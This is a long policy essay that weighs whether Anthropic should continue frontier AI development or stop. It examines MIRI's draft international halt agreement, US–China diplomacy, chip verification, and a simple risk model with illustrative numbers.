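A version of the same error appears in career advice. Someone considering a job at a frontier company hears that one more worker hardly changes how fast AI arrives but could make a real difference to how safe it is. This can be true of a safety job that would otherwise stay empty or go to somebody careless. It is much less plausible for a capabilities job, because whoever would otherwise have taken it would do about the same work.

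There can be good reasons to treat safety and capability differently. Companies make money from better models, so many of them will try to build one whatever Anthropic does. They make little from embedded evaluators, so a practice of that sort may need somebody to go first. Amodei relies on this distinction when he writes, in a sentence Mowshowitz quotes, that with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the field, so he does not fully commit the error. But if rivals have little commercial reason to adopt a practice, they also have little reason to copy it properly. As one would expect, OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation is thinner.

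The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" is harder to reconcile with full replacement. If Anthropic's being first changes what OpenAI does about safety, it very probably also changes how fast OpenAI trains its next model. Defenders of the company's growth should estimate both effects. If, for example, Anthropic's presence brings embedded evaluators forward by six months and dangerous capabilities forward by two, they have to argue that the evaluators, in the form that rivals actually adopt, are worth more than two months of extra time for everyone. Amodei says the gain is larger, but he has not published an estimate of either effect.

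## Judging whether an international halt can be agreed and enforced

A company that stops alone achieves little while its rivals continue, and American companies that stopped together would gain only the time it took Chinese developers to catch up. An international halt would solve both problems because governments would make every developer stop at once. MIRI considers this the only acceptable plan, but Amodei thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable.

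For a halt to work, enough governments have to want it, above all those of the United States and China. They have to be able to check that the others are complying and stop anyone who cheats. They also need a safe way to end the halt, because otherwise it could lead to a worse race than the one it interrupted.

These requirements are not independent, because a government frightened enough to sign would also spend more on inspections and accept more intrusion. Someone who gives governments a 20 per cent chance of wanting a halt, and each of the other three requirements a separate even chance, would put the overall chance at 2.5 per cent. If those three each have an 80 per cent chance once governments are that frightened, the overall chance is about 10 per cent.

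### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. The AI Futures Project calls their proposal Plan S. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

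The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. It measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100 chip, sixteen of which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
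| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| Chips in one place or network | The equivalent of 16 H100s | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum the draft allows for a new model. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

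Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took about 240 times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

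The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could add other members later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

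Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also say the political will does not exist yet, so they propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plans A and B, and Amodei's ladder

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's version of a negotiated slowdown, though Alexander uses the name more loosely for any route to a global pause. Lifland would be satisfied with either Plan A or Plan S. If the talks fail, his fallback is Plan B, in which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China and tries to slow China down.

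Under Plan B, Americans could take only as much time as their lead over China allowed, plus whatever they gained by hindering Chinese developers. If alignment needs many years, that probably wouldn't be enough, which is why Lifland treats Plan B as a last resort.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but it would be easier to put in a treaty because rival governments can agree more easily on how many chips a company used than on what a model can do.

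Amodei describes a range of possible agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. They are part of the third step of his September plan, in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. The more limited agreements require less trust. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and a country that kept the ban would not fall far behind one that broke it. Under a full pause, a government that cheated might build superintelligence first.

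MIRI's staged plan and Amodei's ladder could therefore begin with much the same agreements. But MIRI treats the early stages as steps towards a halt that should come as soon as possible, while Amodei wants to pace development and opposes stopping it.

### Authoritarian states and lost benefits

Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a stop, including that he believes AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States and says "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". A government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state could use such AI to make its rule permanent.

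This is a strong reason for democracies not to stop while China continues, but a much weaker reason to oppose a halt that binds China too, because that halt would also prevent the Chinese government from building superintelligence. The danger would return only if China could cheat undetected. On this point, Amodei's claim that a stop is undesirable depends on his claim that it is infeasible.

Lifland replies that the United States needs a deal with China in any case, because its lead is much shorter than the time alignment will take. Amodei himself wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though tighter export controls might lengthen the lead. Scher and colleagues similarly think a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company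 caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

Amodei could answer that he wants to slow development rather than stop it, so China would catch up more gradually. He also supports talks. But Lifland notes that the November essay says little about international coordination and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

Other critics doubt that an American victory would be safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. It also questions whether China would let the United States reach superintelligence first without starting a preventive war. Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people could end up controlling the technology. Amodei partly shares this worry, since he ranks AI companies as the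 next danger after authoritarian governments.

A halt would create some dangers of the same kind. Governments would track chips and keep lists of researchers, and officials could abuse those powers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He was attacking Amodei's proposals, which are much milder than a halt, so his complaint applies more strongly to a halt.

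Amodei's other reason is the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a ten-year delay would mean death for people in that position.

By a rough calculation, a halt that delayed advanced AI by ten years would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about four percentage points. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths that it would have prevented. That is about four percent of the eight billion people extinction would kill. The calculation overstates the deaths a halt would cause, because researchers could still use existing systems and build narrow ones for medicine. It also leaves out everyone not yet born, whose lives would count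 heavily in favour of caution.

So if careful companies can make the risk very small without a halt, as Amodei believes, the benefits are a good reason to oppose one. They matter much less to someone who thinks a halt would cut the risk from 40 to 5 per cent.

A pause would cost companies less than it first seems. Live in the Future calculates that a six-month pause by every frontier company would cost them more than $60 billion in annual revenue. That figure is growth they would miss, and it assumes that the extraordinary growth of early 2026 would have continued. The companies would keep their existing customers.

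### Whether governments would gain by stopping

Politicians and commentators often treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts this description for a classic nuclear arms race but not for AI, where the payoffs are different because the winner may build something that kills its own citizens as well.

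A preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commented on drafts.

A small game with invented numbers shows how self-interest can favour either racing or halting. Two governments each choose one, and if both halt, each scores 0. If the race is won safely, the winner gains 50 and the loser loses 50. In a catastrophe, each loses 200. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

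| Chance of catastrophe if one races | Chance if both race | Racing while the other halts | Racing while the other races | Halting while the other races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 25 | −30 | −65 | Race whatever the other does |
| 30% | 40% | −25 | −80 | −95 | Do what the other does |
| 30% | 60% | −25 | −120 | −95 | Halt whatever the other does |

When the risk of catastrophe is low, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government would sign a halt only if it expected violations to be punished. When racing makes a catastrophe much more likely, a selfish government should stop even if its rival doesn't. In between, each government would stop if it were sure the other had, so the agreement depends mostly on verification.

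Fear of a rival gives a government no new reason to race if that rival has verifiably stopped, because the rival can't win. If defeat means a loss of 150 instead of 50, racing becomes more attractive only when the other side is also racing.

The game leaves out disagreements within governments, lobbying by companies, and the possibility that governments may judge the risk differently. If China puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the United States puts it at 10, the United States will race even though China would have been willing to stop. *The Selfish Moratorium* sensibly points out that governments act on the harm they perceive. It argues that experts, the public and policymakers have come to see uncontrolled superintelligence as more harmful, and cites as one sign the more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter.

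### Washington and Beijing since September

The American government still talks as though the race were a prisoner's dilemma. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The day after the essay, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

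Beijing did not welcome the essay either. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo also called for "open and inclusive" development of AI, which suggests that the government is not preparing to halt it.

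Amodei asked for China's cooperation on safety in the same essay in which he asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing will wonder what cooperation looks like on those terms. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem, because China would help run the agreement and the same limits would bind American companies.

Relations then improved. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how people keep control of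 them, and that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not go into what superintelligence means. It adds that the United States had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the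 two countries should together prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any globalist regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, and would not allow it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes the speech, in which he also said the technology has some bad elements that need careful handling.

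So the two governments have reached the lowest rungs of Amodei's ladder, but none of these agreements limits what anyone may train. Xi's language is friendlier to joint rules than Trump's, but general support for human control requires no concessions from him, and China has not offered to restrain its own developers. Bessent may be right that China won't pause, but his government could find out by asking. A useful first question for the talks, suggested by the Center for American Progress, is what kind of security threat would be serious enough for both countries to slow down.

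The American public seems more willing than its president to support a halt. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. This is real support, but the institute campaigns for such a ban, and the question didn't mention China or what people would give up. The survey was also taken before the incidents of 2026. At about the same time as the survey, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

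Public support also has to influence the people who can sign a treaty. In the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the Democrats' gains in November fall far short of that. A president can make less formal agreements without the Senate, but Trump remains president until January 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, the halt that would matter most is one that Trump and Xi agree on. Probably only a serious AI disaster, or evidence that frightened both of them, would change their minds in time.

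### Counting chips and watching researchers

Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes these conditions and treats the proposal as a very complex form of arms control. Anthropic concedes the main difficulty, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Live in the Future).

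Chips are easier to count than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each new one from the factory. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Once a cluster was under supervision, inspectors would check whether its owner was running finished models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check through the chips themselves.

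At the H100's rated speed, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach the limit for training new models, and longer in practice, which is a sensible margin. But the same cluster could reach the limit for further training of an existing model in 73 days, so someone with a stolen copy of a strong model might improve it considerably without being noticed.

A secret project with more chips could go much further. Training a new model in three months with 100 times the legal computation would take about 26,000 H100s running at half their rated speed. They would cost roughly $800 million and use as much electricity as a large factory. A good intelligence agency could probably find one such site, but proving that none exists is harder. If the world had ten million such chips, an inventory that was 99 per cent complete would miss 100,000, enough for nearly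 four of these projects. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the number of unmonitored chips matters, rather than their share of the total.

Satellites can't detect research, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. The draft therefore relies on inspectors interviewing them and governments protecting those who report violations. Embedded evaluators could do some of the same work. METR's study at Anthropic suggests this would be difficult, because METR's staff had the company's cooperation and still could not measure the speed-up precisely. Inspectors would have an easier task if they only had to find out whether a banned team existed, but a government might try to mislead them.

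Arms control has a mixed record on this kind of checking. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the destruction of missiles, so rivals who distrust each other can accept inspections. Limits on research have been harder to verify. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments suspected this for years but could not prove it.

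Treaties also take time. The START agreement on nuclear weapons followed nine years of on-and-off talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. That is a fair result for nuclear weapons, but if MIRI is right, a single failure with superintelligence would be fatal. Scher and colleagues accept this and use the old treaties only as evidence that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

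Their proposal has also become harder to carry out since they published it in November 2025. They thought it would be enough if governments adopted it then, but warned that progress could weaken it. Once existing models can do much of the research, inspectors have to control how people run those models as well as how they train new ones, which means watching far more ordinary use. Claude already leads some of the research at Anthropic. From outside the computer, an agent redesigning a training algorithm looks much like one writing payroll software, and inspectors can't interview an agent as a possible whistleblower, as they could a researcher.

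An advocate of a halt can argue that governments should start now because every month of delay makes verification harder, while a sceptic can argue that if a halt needs several years of preparation, it is already too late.

### Stopping a government that cheats

The draft would deny countries outside the agreement chips and chipmaking machines. Since most of the world depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips, this would be quite effective for some years. If it failed, members would try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt a country's AI project. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once the two leading powers do, partly because members could keep using supervised AI infrastructure.

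Smaller countries would have to obey rules that two governments wrote. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes giving the power to restrict dangerous systems to a body that represents more than one coalition, involves the United Nations, and lets the most exposed countries help set standards. Such a body would have more legitimacy but would almost certainly take longer to set up.

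None of this would work against the United States or China. Neither can disarm the other, and military strikes on data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. The draft calls measures against suspected violators "Protective Actions" and includes a process for settling disputes so that countries use them less often. If the United States or China broke the halt, the only dependable penalty would be that the other resumed training.

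That penalty works if the victim notices soon enough to catch up. The draft leaves existing chips in place so people can keep using AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country could therefore break out quickly. A country that broke the agreement openly might need only months to train a model far beyond the limit, and one that broke it secretly would gain however much time passed before anyone noticed. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the warning to perhaps ten years or more, but would also take away most of the AI people already use.

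A race carries a risk of war too, since a government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first has a reason to attack before that happens. A halt lowers that risk if it makes each government more confident about what the other is doing. If it makes them suspicious without giving inspectors enough access to resolve those suspicions, it could be worse than no agreement.

### Ending the halt

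A badly designed halt could make AI development more dangerous after it ends. Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years but let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If the world's computing power doubles each year, it will be 32 times as large when the ban ends. With algorithms also improving at the historical rate, developers could train models with nearly 8,000 times as much effective computation as before. Companies would race to be first, skipping the intermediate systems that researchers might have learned from. If governments also banned algorithm research and that ban held, the jump would be 32 times, and limiting chip production as well would make it smaller.

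A halt that collapsed would be worse than one that ended on schedule, because a government that discovered a secret project would have to restart its own in a hurry, probably under military control and without outside evaluators. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to choose between letting a covert project build superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. Even a false rumour of such a project could force leaders to make that choice.

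The draft suggests possible conditions for a planned end to the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. A single project would then proceed carefully under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

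It isn't obvious how anyone could meet the first two conditions. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that the most serious alignment problems may appear only in models near human ability. If so, researchers barred from building stronger models can't show that their methods work on them, and the halt's conditions would never be met. MIRI would reply that people can't yet survive experiments on stronger models, so theory and the study of existing models have to come first. Governments could compromise by raising the limits a little at a time and pausing after each step to study the new models. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either country could block every increase, and the country that was behind when the halt began would have the least reason to agree to one.

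## Combining the estimates into a verdict

If Anthropic stopped, the world would lose whatever a careful company adds at the frontier, but the chance of an international halt might improve. A small model shows how large one effect has to be to outweigh the other. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and neither side has published it.

### The model

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
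| p | The chance of an international halt if Anthropic carries on |
| d | The amount by which Anthropic's stopping raises that chance |
| h | The risk of catastrophe if there is a halt |
| R1 | The risk without a halt if Anthropic carries on |
| R2 | The risk without a halt if Anthropic stops |

If Anthropic carries on, the total risk is ph + (1 − p)R1. If it stops, the chance of a halt becomes p + d, so the total risk is (p + d)h + (1 − p − d)R2. Carrying on is better when the first total is smaller than the second. Subtracting ph from both and collecting the terms that contain d gives the condition for carrying on:

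(1 − p)(R2 − R1) > d(R2 − h)

The left side is the safety Anthropic adds by staying. R2 − R1 is how much safer the world is with the company at the frontier, and this counts only in futures where governments don't agree on a halt anyway. The right side is the safety Anthropic adds by stopping, which is the extra chance of a halt multiplied by the risk that a halt removes.

Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard might choose p = 0.05, R1 = 0.20, R2 = 0.25 and h = 0.05. The left side is then 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the right side is 0.20 × d. Stopping is better only if d is more than about 0.24, which means stopping would have to raise the chance of a halt from 5 per cent to more than about 29 per cent. One company is very unlikely to have that effect while the US government opposes any global restraint and the Chinese government has offered none.

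Someone much more pessimistic might choose p = 0.10, R1 = 0.94, R2 = 0.95 and h = 0.20. The left side falls to 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.009, and the right side becomes 0.75 × d. Stopping is then better if it raises the chance of a halt by just 1.2 points, from 10 per cent to 11.2.

| Total risk | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic carries on | 19.25% | 86.6% |
| It stops, and the chance of a halt doesn't change | 24% | 87.5% |
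| It stops, and the chance of a halt rises by five points | 23% | 83.75% |

Even if these two people both expect a stop by Anthropic to raise the chance of a halt by five points, the first should want the company to carry on and the second should want it to stop.

### Why the difficulty of alignment counts twice

The rise that stopping has to achieve is about 20 times smaller in the pessimist's case, mostly because of two changes. The safety that Anthropic adds shrinks from five points to one, which makes the required rise five times smaller. The risk that a halt removes grows from 20 points to 75, which makes it nearly four times smaller again. The difference in p has almost no effect.

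Both changes follow from the difficulty of alignment. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful company will fail almost as often as a careless one, so its care helps little. The futures without a halt are also much worse, so getting a halt is worth more. The pessimist also expects a halt to be riskier, because governments might end it before researchers have learned enough, but still puts that risk at 20 per cent, far below the risk of a race.

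If alignment is easy, a careful company again adds very little, but the verdict is reversed. Suppose the risk without a halt is 1 per cent with Anthropic and 2 per cent without it, a halt would cut it to half a per cent, and p is still 0.05. Anthropic lowers the risk by one percentage point, as it does for the pessimist, but to make up for that, stopping would have to raise the chance of a halt by 63 points, because there is so little risk for a halt to remove.

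So the size of Anthropic's contribution matters less than how it compares with the benefit of a halt. Without a halt, Anthropic provides two-thirds of that benefit in the easy case, a quarter in the moderately hard case, and one seventy-fifth in the pessimist's case. Anthropic stopping is better only if it would cause a halt in more than that share of the futures that would otherwise not have one.

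### Which cruxes carry the weight

The model's result depends little on p, the chance that governments will agree to a halt, though much of the public argument is about p. If the first person put p at 50 per cent instead of 5, stopping would still have to add 12.5 points to it. The Treasury secretary's remark that the Chinese won't pause is therefore a weak argument about Anthropic unless he also means that nothing Anthropic does would change their minds.

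The effect of a stop on that chance, d, matters much more and is harder to estimate. Because the model is linear in d, a one in ten chance of adding 20 percentage points counts the same as a certainty of adding two, so a critic doesn't need to think a stop would probably work. Two points would be enough for the pessimist but far too little for the other person.

Most people are unsure how hard alignment is. Someone who gives both cases some probability should weigh the gain from staying if one holds against the gain from stopping if the other does, and the answer depends on d.

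| Rise in the chance of a halt if Anthropic stops | Probability of the very hard case above which stopping is better |
|---|---|
| 1 point | None; staying is better in both cases |
| 2 points | 88% |
| 5 points | 57% |
| 10 points | 29% |
| 25 points | Any; stopping is better in both cases |

Someone who expects a rise of two points should want Anthropic to stop only if they are very confident that alignment is hard, but for someone who expects a rise of ten points, being seriously worried that it is hard is enough. Few people in this debate give a figure for d, although the verdict depends on it across quite a wide range of views about alignment.

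The five points that Anthropic adds in the moderately hard case are also probably too high, because rivals have mostly copied the practices that were easy to adopt, and a lead of under a month adds little safety. If the company is one of four that are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, and is ten points safer than the others, its own care lowers the total risk by only 2.5 points. The other 2.5 have to come from making its rivals safer. Without them, stopping would need to add only about 12 points to the chance of a halt, instead of 24.

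The difference could even be negative. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic draws its rivals further into the race to superintelligence, R1 might be 0.27 and R2 0.25. The left side of the inequality would then be negative, and stopping would lower the total risk by about 1.9 points even if it had no effect on governments. Amodei's case requires R1 to be smaller than R2.

If Anthropic stopped today, though, only its future effect on the speed of the race would count. That effect is probably small, because OpenAI and Google are weeks behind and ready to hire Anthropic's staff.

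If stopping would not change the chance of a halt, even the pessimist has a reason to want Anthropic to stay, because the total risk is 86.6 per cent with it and 87.5 per cent without. The 0.9-point difference is small compared with the remaining risk, but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 72 million expected deaths. It depends entirely on the pessimist's guess that Anthropic is one point safer than whoever would replace it. If Alexander is right that unilateral stopping makes a global pause less likely, d is negative and the case for staying is stronger, but Mowshowitz expects stopping to make a pause more likely.

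Stopping needn't be permanent, either. If nobody follows, a conditional pause like Irving's adds much less risk than closing. If it adds one point of risk instead of five, R2 falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and the pause has to raise the chance of a halt by only about six points. That is still a lot for one company, but the two camps disagree much less about this kind of stop than about closing Anthropic.

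### What the model leaves out

The model counts only catastrophe, so it leaves out the benefits lost in a halt. Amodei argues that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", above all in medicine. The rough calculation in the discussion of an international halt equated the deaths from a ten-year delay with about four percentage points of extinction risk. Adding four points to h raises the required effect of a stop from 24 points to about 30 in the moderately hard case, but only from 1.2 to about 1.3 in the pessimist's. Lost benefits therefore matter a good deal to somebody who already leans towards staying, but hardly at all to somebody who expects a race to end in disaster.

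The model also leaves out who controls an AI system that works as intended. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He thinks several competing companies are much safer than a single one, and would add open-weight models as well. By that standard, Anthropic does good by being another competitor, but would do harm if it got far enough ahead to act alone. A halt run by two governments also worries him, because he regards many proposed remedies for misuse as steps towards totalitarianism. He says he would change his preference if he believed one AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction, so his view still depends on alignment.

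People may also lose power to the AI systems themselves, with the developers' consent. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz asks how far the companies' plans amount to letting their own AIs take over for good reasons. The only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. He also quotes an Axios report that executives were criticising a common view inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. He takes this to be largely OpenAI's line about a competitor, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic plans.

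Anyone who counts such outcomes as catastrophes should raise both R1 and R2. If they add ten points to each in the moderately hard case, Anthropic still lowers risk by five points by staying, but a halt now removes 30 points of risk instead of 20. Stopping then has to raise the chance of a halt by about 16 points, not 24. If a halt run by governments could also lead to tyranny, h rises too, which offsets some of that change.

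Finally, the model's five numbers can be set separately, but in practice they tend to move together. Evidence that alignment is very hard would raise the estimated risk of not halting. It would also frighten governments, so p and perhaps d would rise as well. Such evidence therefore counts for more than it appears to in the model.

Similarly, a company that rivals watch closely can do more by setting a good example, and would also attract more attention by stopping. A defender who claims that Anthropic's example changed OpenAI's behaviour can't simply assume that Anthropic's stopping would change nothing. The defender can answer that companies copy only what is easy, and that stopping would be the hardest example to follow.

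### Building what may kill everyone

Some critics would reject Anthropic's course even if every estimate came out in its favour, because they think nobody should build a thing that may kill everyone. Mowshowitz, who says he isn't a deontologist, calls doing so "deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever its results. He accepts that a person might build it anyway after weighing harms and benefits, so long as that person doesn't pretend the act is innocent. He completely rejects the excuse that somebody else will build it if I don't.

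The inequality supports him on that point. If somebody else would do exactly the same thing, R1 equals R2, and Anthropic adds nothing by staying. Any effect on the chance of a halt, however slight, then favours stopping, and if there is no effect, the rule against building still favours it. To justify staying, Amodei needs the stronger claim that others would build AI less safely without Anthropic.

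Suppose that claim is true, and Anthropic lowers the total risk from 23 per cent to about 19. A strict believer in the rule still says no, because nobody has asked the eight billion people at risk whether they accept 19 per cent. The best answer is that those people would face a larger risk if the careful company withdrew, and would presumably prefer the smaller one. This answer is strong if the estimates are right, but the company makes them itself and profits from the conclusion that it should continue.

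Buterin suggests that in a typical conflict the other side has equally good reason to think it is right. The inequality applies to one company at a time, so it misses this problem. If OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and several Chinese developers each estimate that their presence makes the world a little safer, all of them carry on, although they can hardly all be right. A company could reduce the problem by letting outsiders make the estimate and by saying beforehand what result would make it stop.

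One of Alexander's replies to the moral objection, as Mowshowitz reports it, is to compare working on frontier AI with using it. Mowshowitz is appalled because one customer affects the industry far less than an engineer who builds the models, and he is right about that difference. Still, customers pay for training, and many critics of the companies are customers. A rule that forbids the engineer's contribution but allows the customer's has to depend on how much each one adds, so it can't ignore consequences. It can still be a very strong presumption against building, which is close to Mowshowitz's view that a person needs a damn good reason.

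### Analogies for a company that stays in the race

Alexander also replies that his critics confuse failing to get an agreement with surrendering. If the attempt at a mutual pause fails, he says, the next step should not be to press the better side to give up. He offers four analogies and admits that none is perfect. Pace reproduced them on 3 December 2026 and answered with four of his own.

The two sets of stories mostly begin at different moments. In Alexander's, the bargaining has failed and nobody can restrain the worse side. In two of Pace's, the reader runs a government that has just restrained that side and has to decide what to do about the people who joined the race in response. In the model's terms, Alexander describes a future without a halt and Pace something close to a future with one, so both can be right about their own story.

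In Alexander's election analogy, the equivalent of SURA would be for Democratic candidates to drop out partway through the race. The analogy's weakness is still that an extra candidate doesn't make an election deadlier. Alexander also says that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or arms makers to stop supplying it. This comparison captures the danger of leaving the field to someone worse, and it suits people who mainly fear a Chinese victory. But Ukraine is defending itself against an invader, and a mistake with its weapons would not kill everyone on both sides. Anthropic's closest rivals, moreover, are American companies, which would not conquer it if it stopped.

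In his nuclear analogy, every country should sign a disarmament treaty, but none should give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Nuclear weapons can deter attack without being used. But a superintelligence that its makers can't align would endanger them as soon as they switched it on, and owning one wouldn't deter a rival from building another. A country that keeps its weapons might be better compared to a company that keeps its present models but declines to build the next one.

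In Pace's nuclear story, firing more than 100 warheads causes human extinction, whoever fires them, because the smoke ends all farming. Badistan secretly builds up its arsenal so that it can threaten extinction and take power, and Thirdistan races to make the same threat first. Pace asks whether you would reward or punish Thirdistan if you ran Goodistan and had disrupted Badistan's plan. The story explains well why good intentions may not matter, but it assumes that care can't prevent the catastrophe. That is true of firing more than 100 warheads, but Amodei believes there is a careful way to build powerful AI. Thirdistan also differs from Anthropic in intending to threaten everyone with extinction.

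Pace's story of a second Mexican militia arming against the cartels has the same setting. Alexander's best answer is that nobody in the AI race has the power to arrest both groups. If somebody did, he would want them to use it, since he prefers a pause that includes governments. Pace can reply that the prospect of punishment affects what people do. If the second militia expects a reward whenever the first one fails, more citizens will form militias. For the same reason, a government that later imposed a halt should not give the careful companies special privileges for having raced.

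Both men also use social media as a comparison. Alexander thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it, and doesn't ask honest people to leave, because bad people would then dominate it. An honest user adds something good to the platform with little downside, so the comparison is persuasive for an alignment researcher who stays at a company, but less so for the company itself, whose role is closer to building the platform.

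Pace imagines a social network, TwitBook, so addictive that its users stop eating and drinking, and many have died. Some people respond by building FaceSpace, which is just as deadly. They plan to make it safe once everybody has joined, or else to persuade everyone to give up social media. This fairly describes Alexander's Plan C, in which companies win the race first and do most of the safety work afterwards. It fits Amodei less well, because he says Anthropic makes its models safe as it goes. The best answer on Alexander's behalf is that if TwitBook will kill everyone anyway, a rival that wins over its users and is then made safe would save them. Whether to join its builders depends on how likely the repair is to work, and on whether FaceSpace attracts people who would never have used TwitBook. Those are the questions behind R1 and R2.

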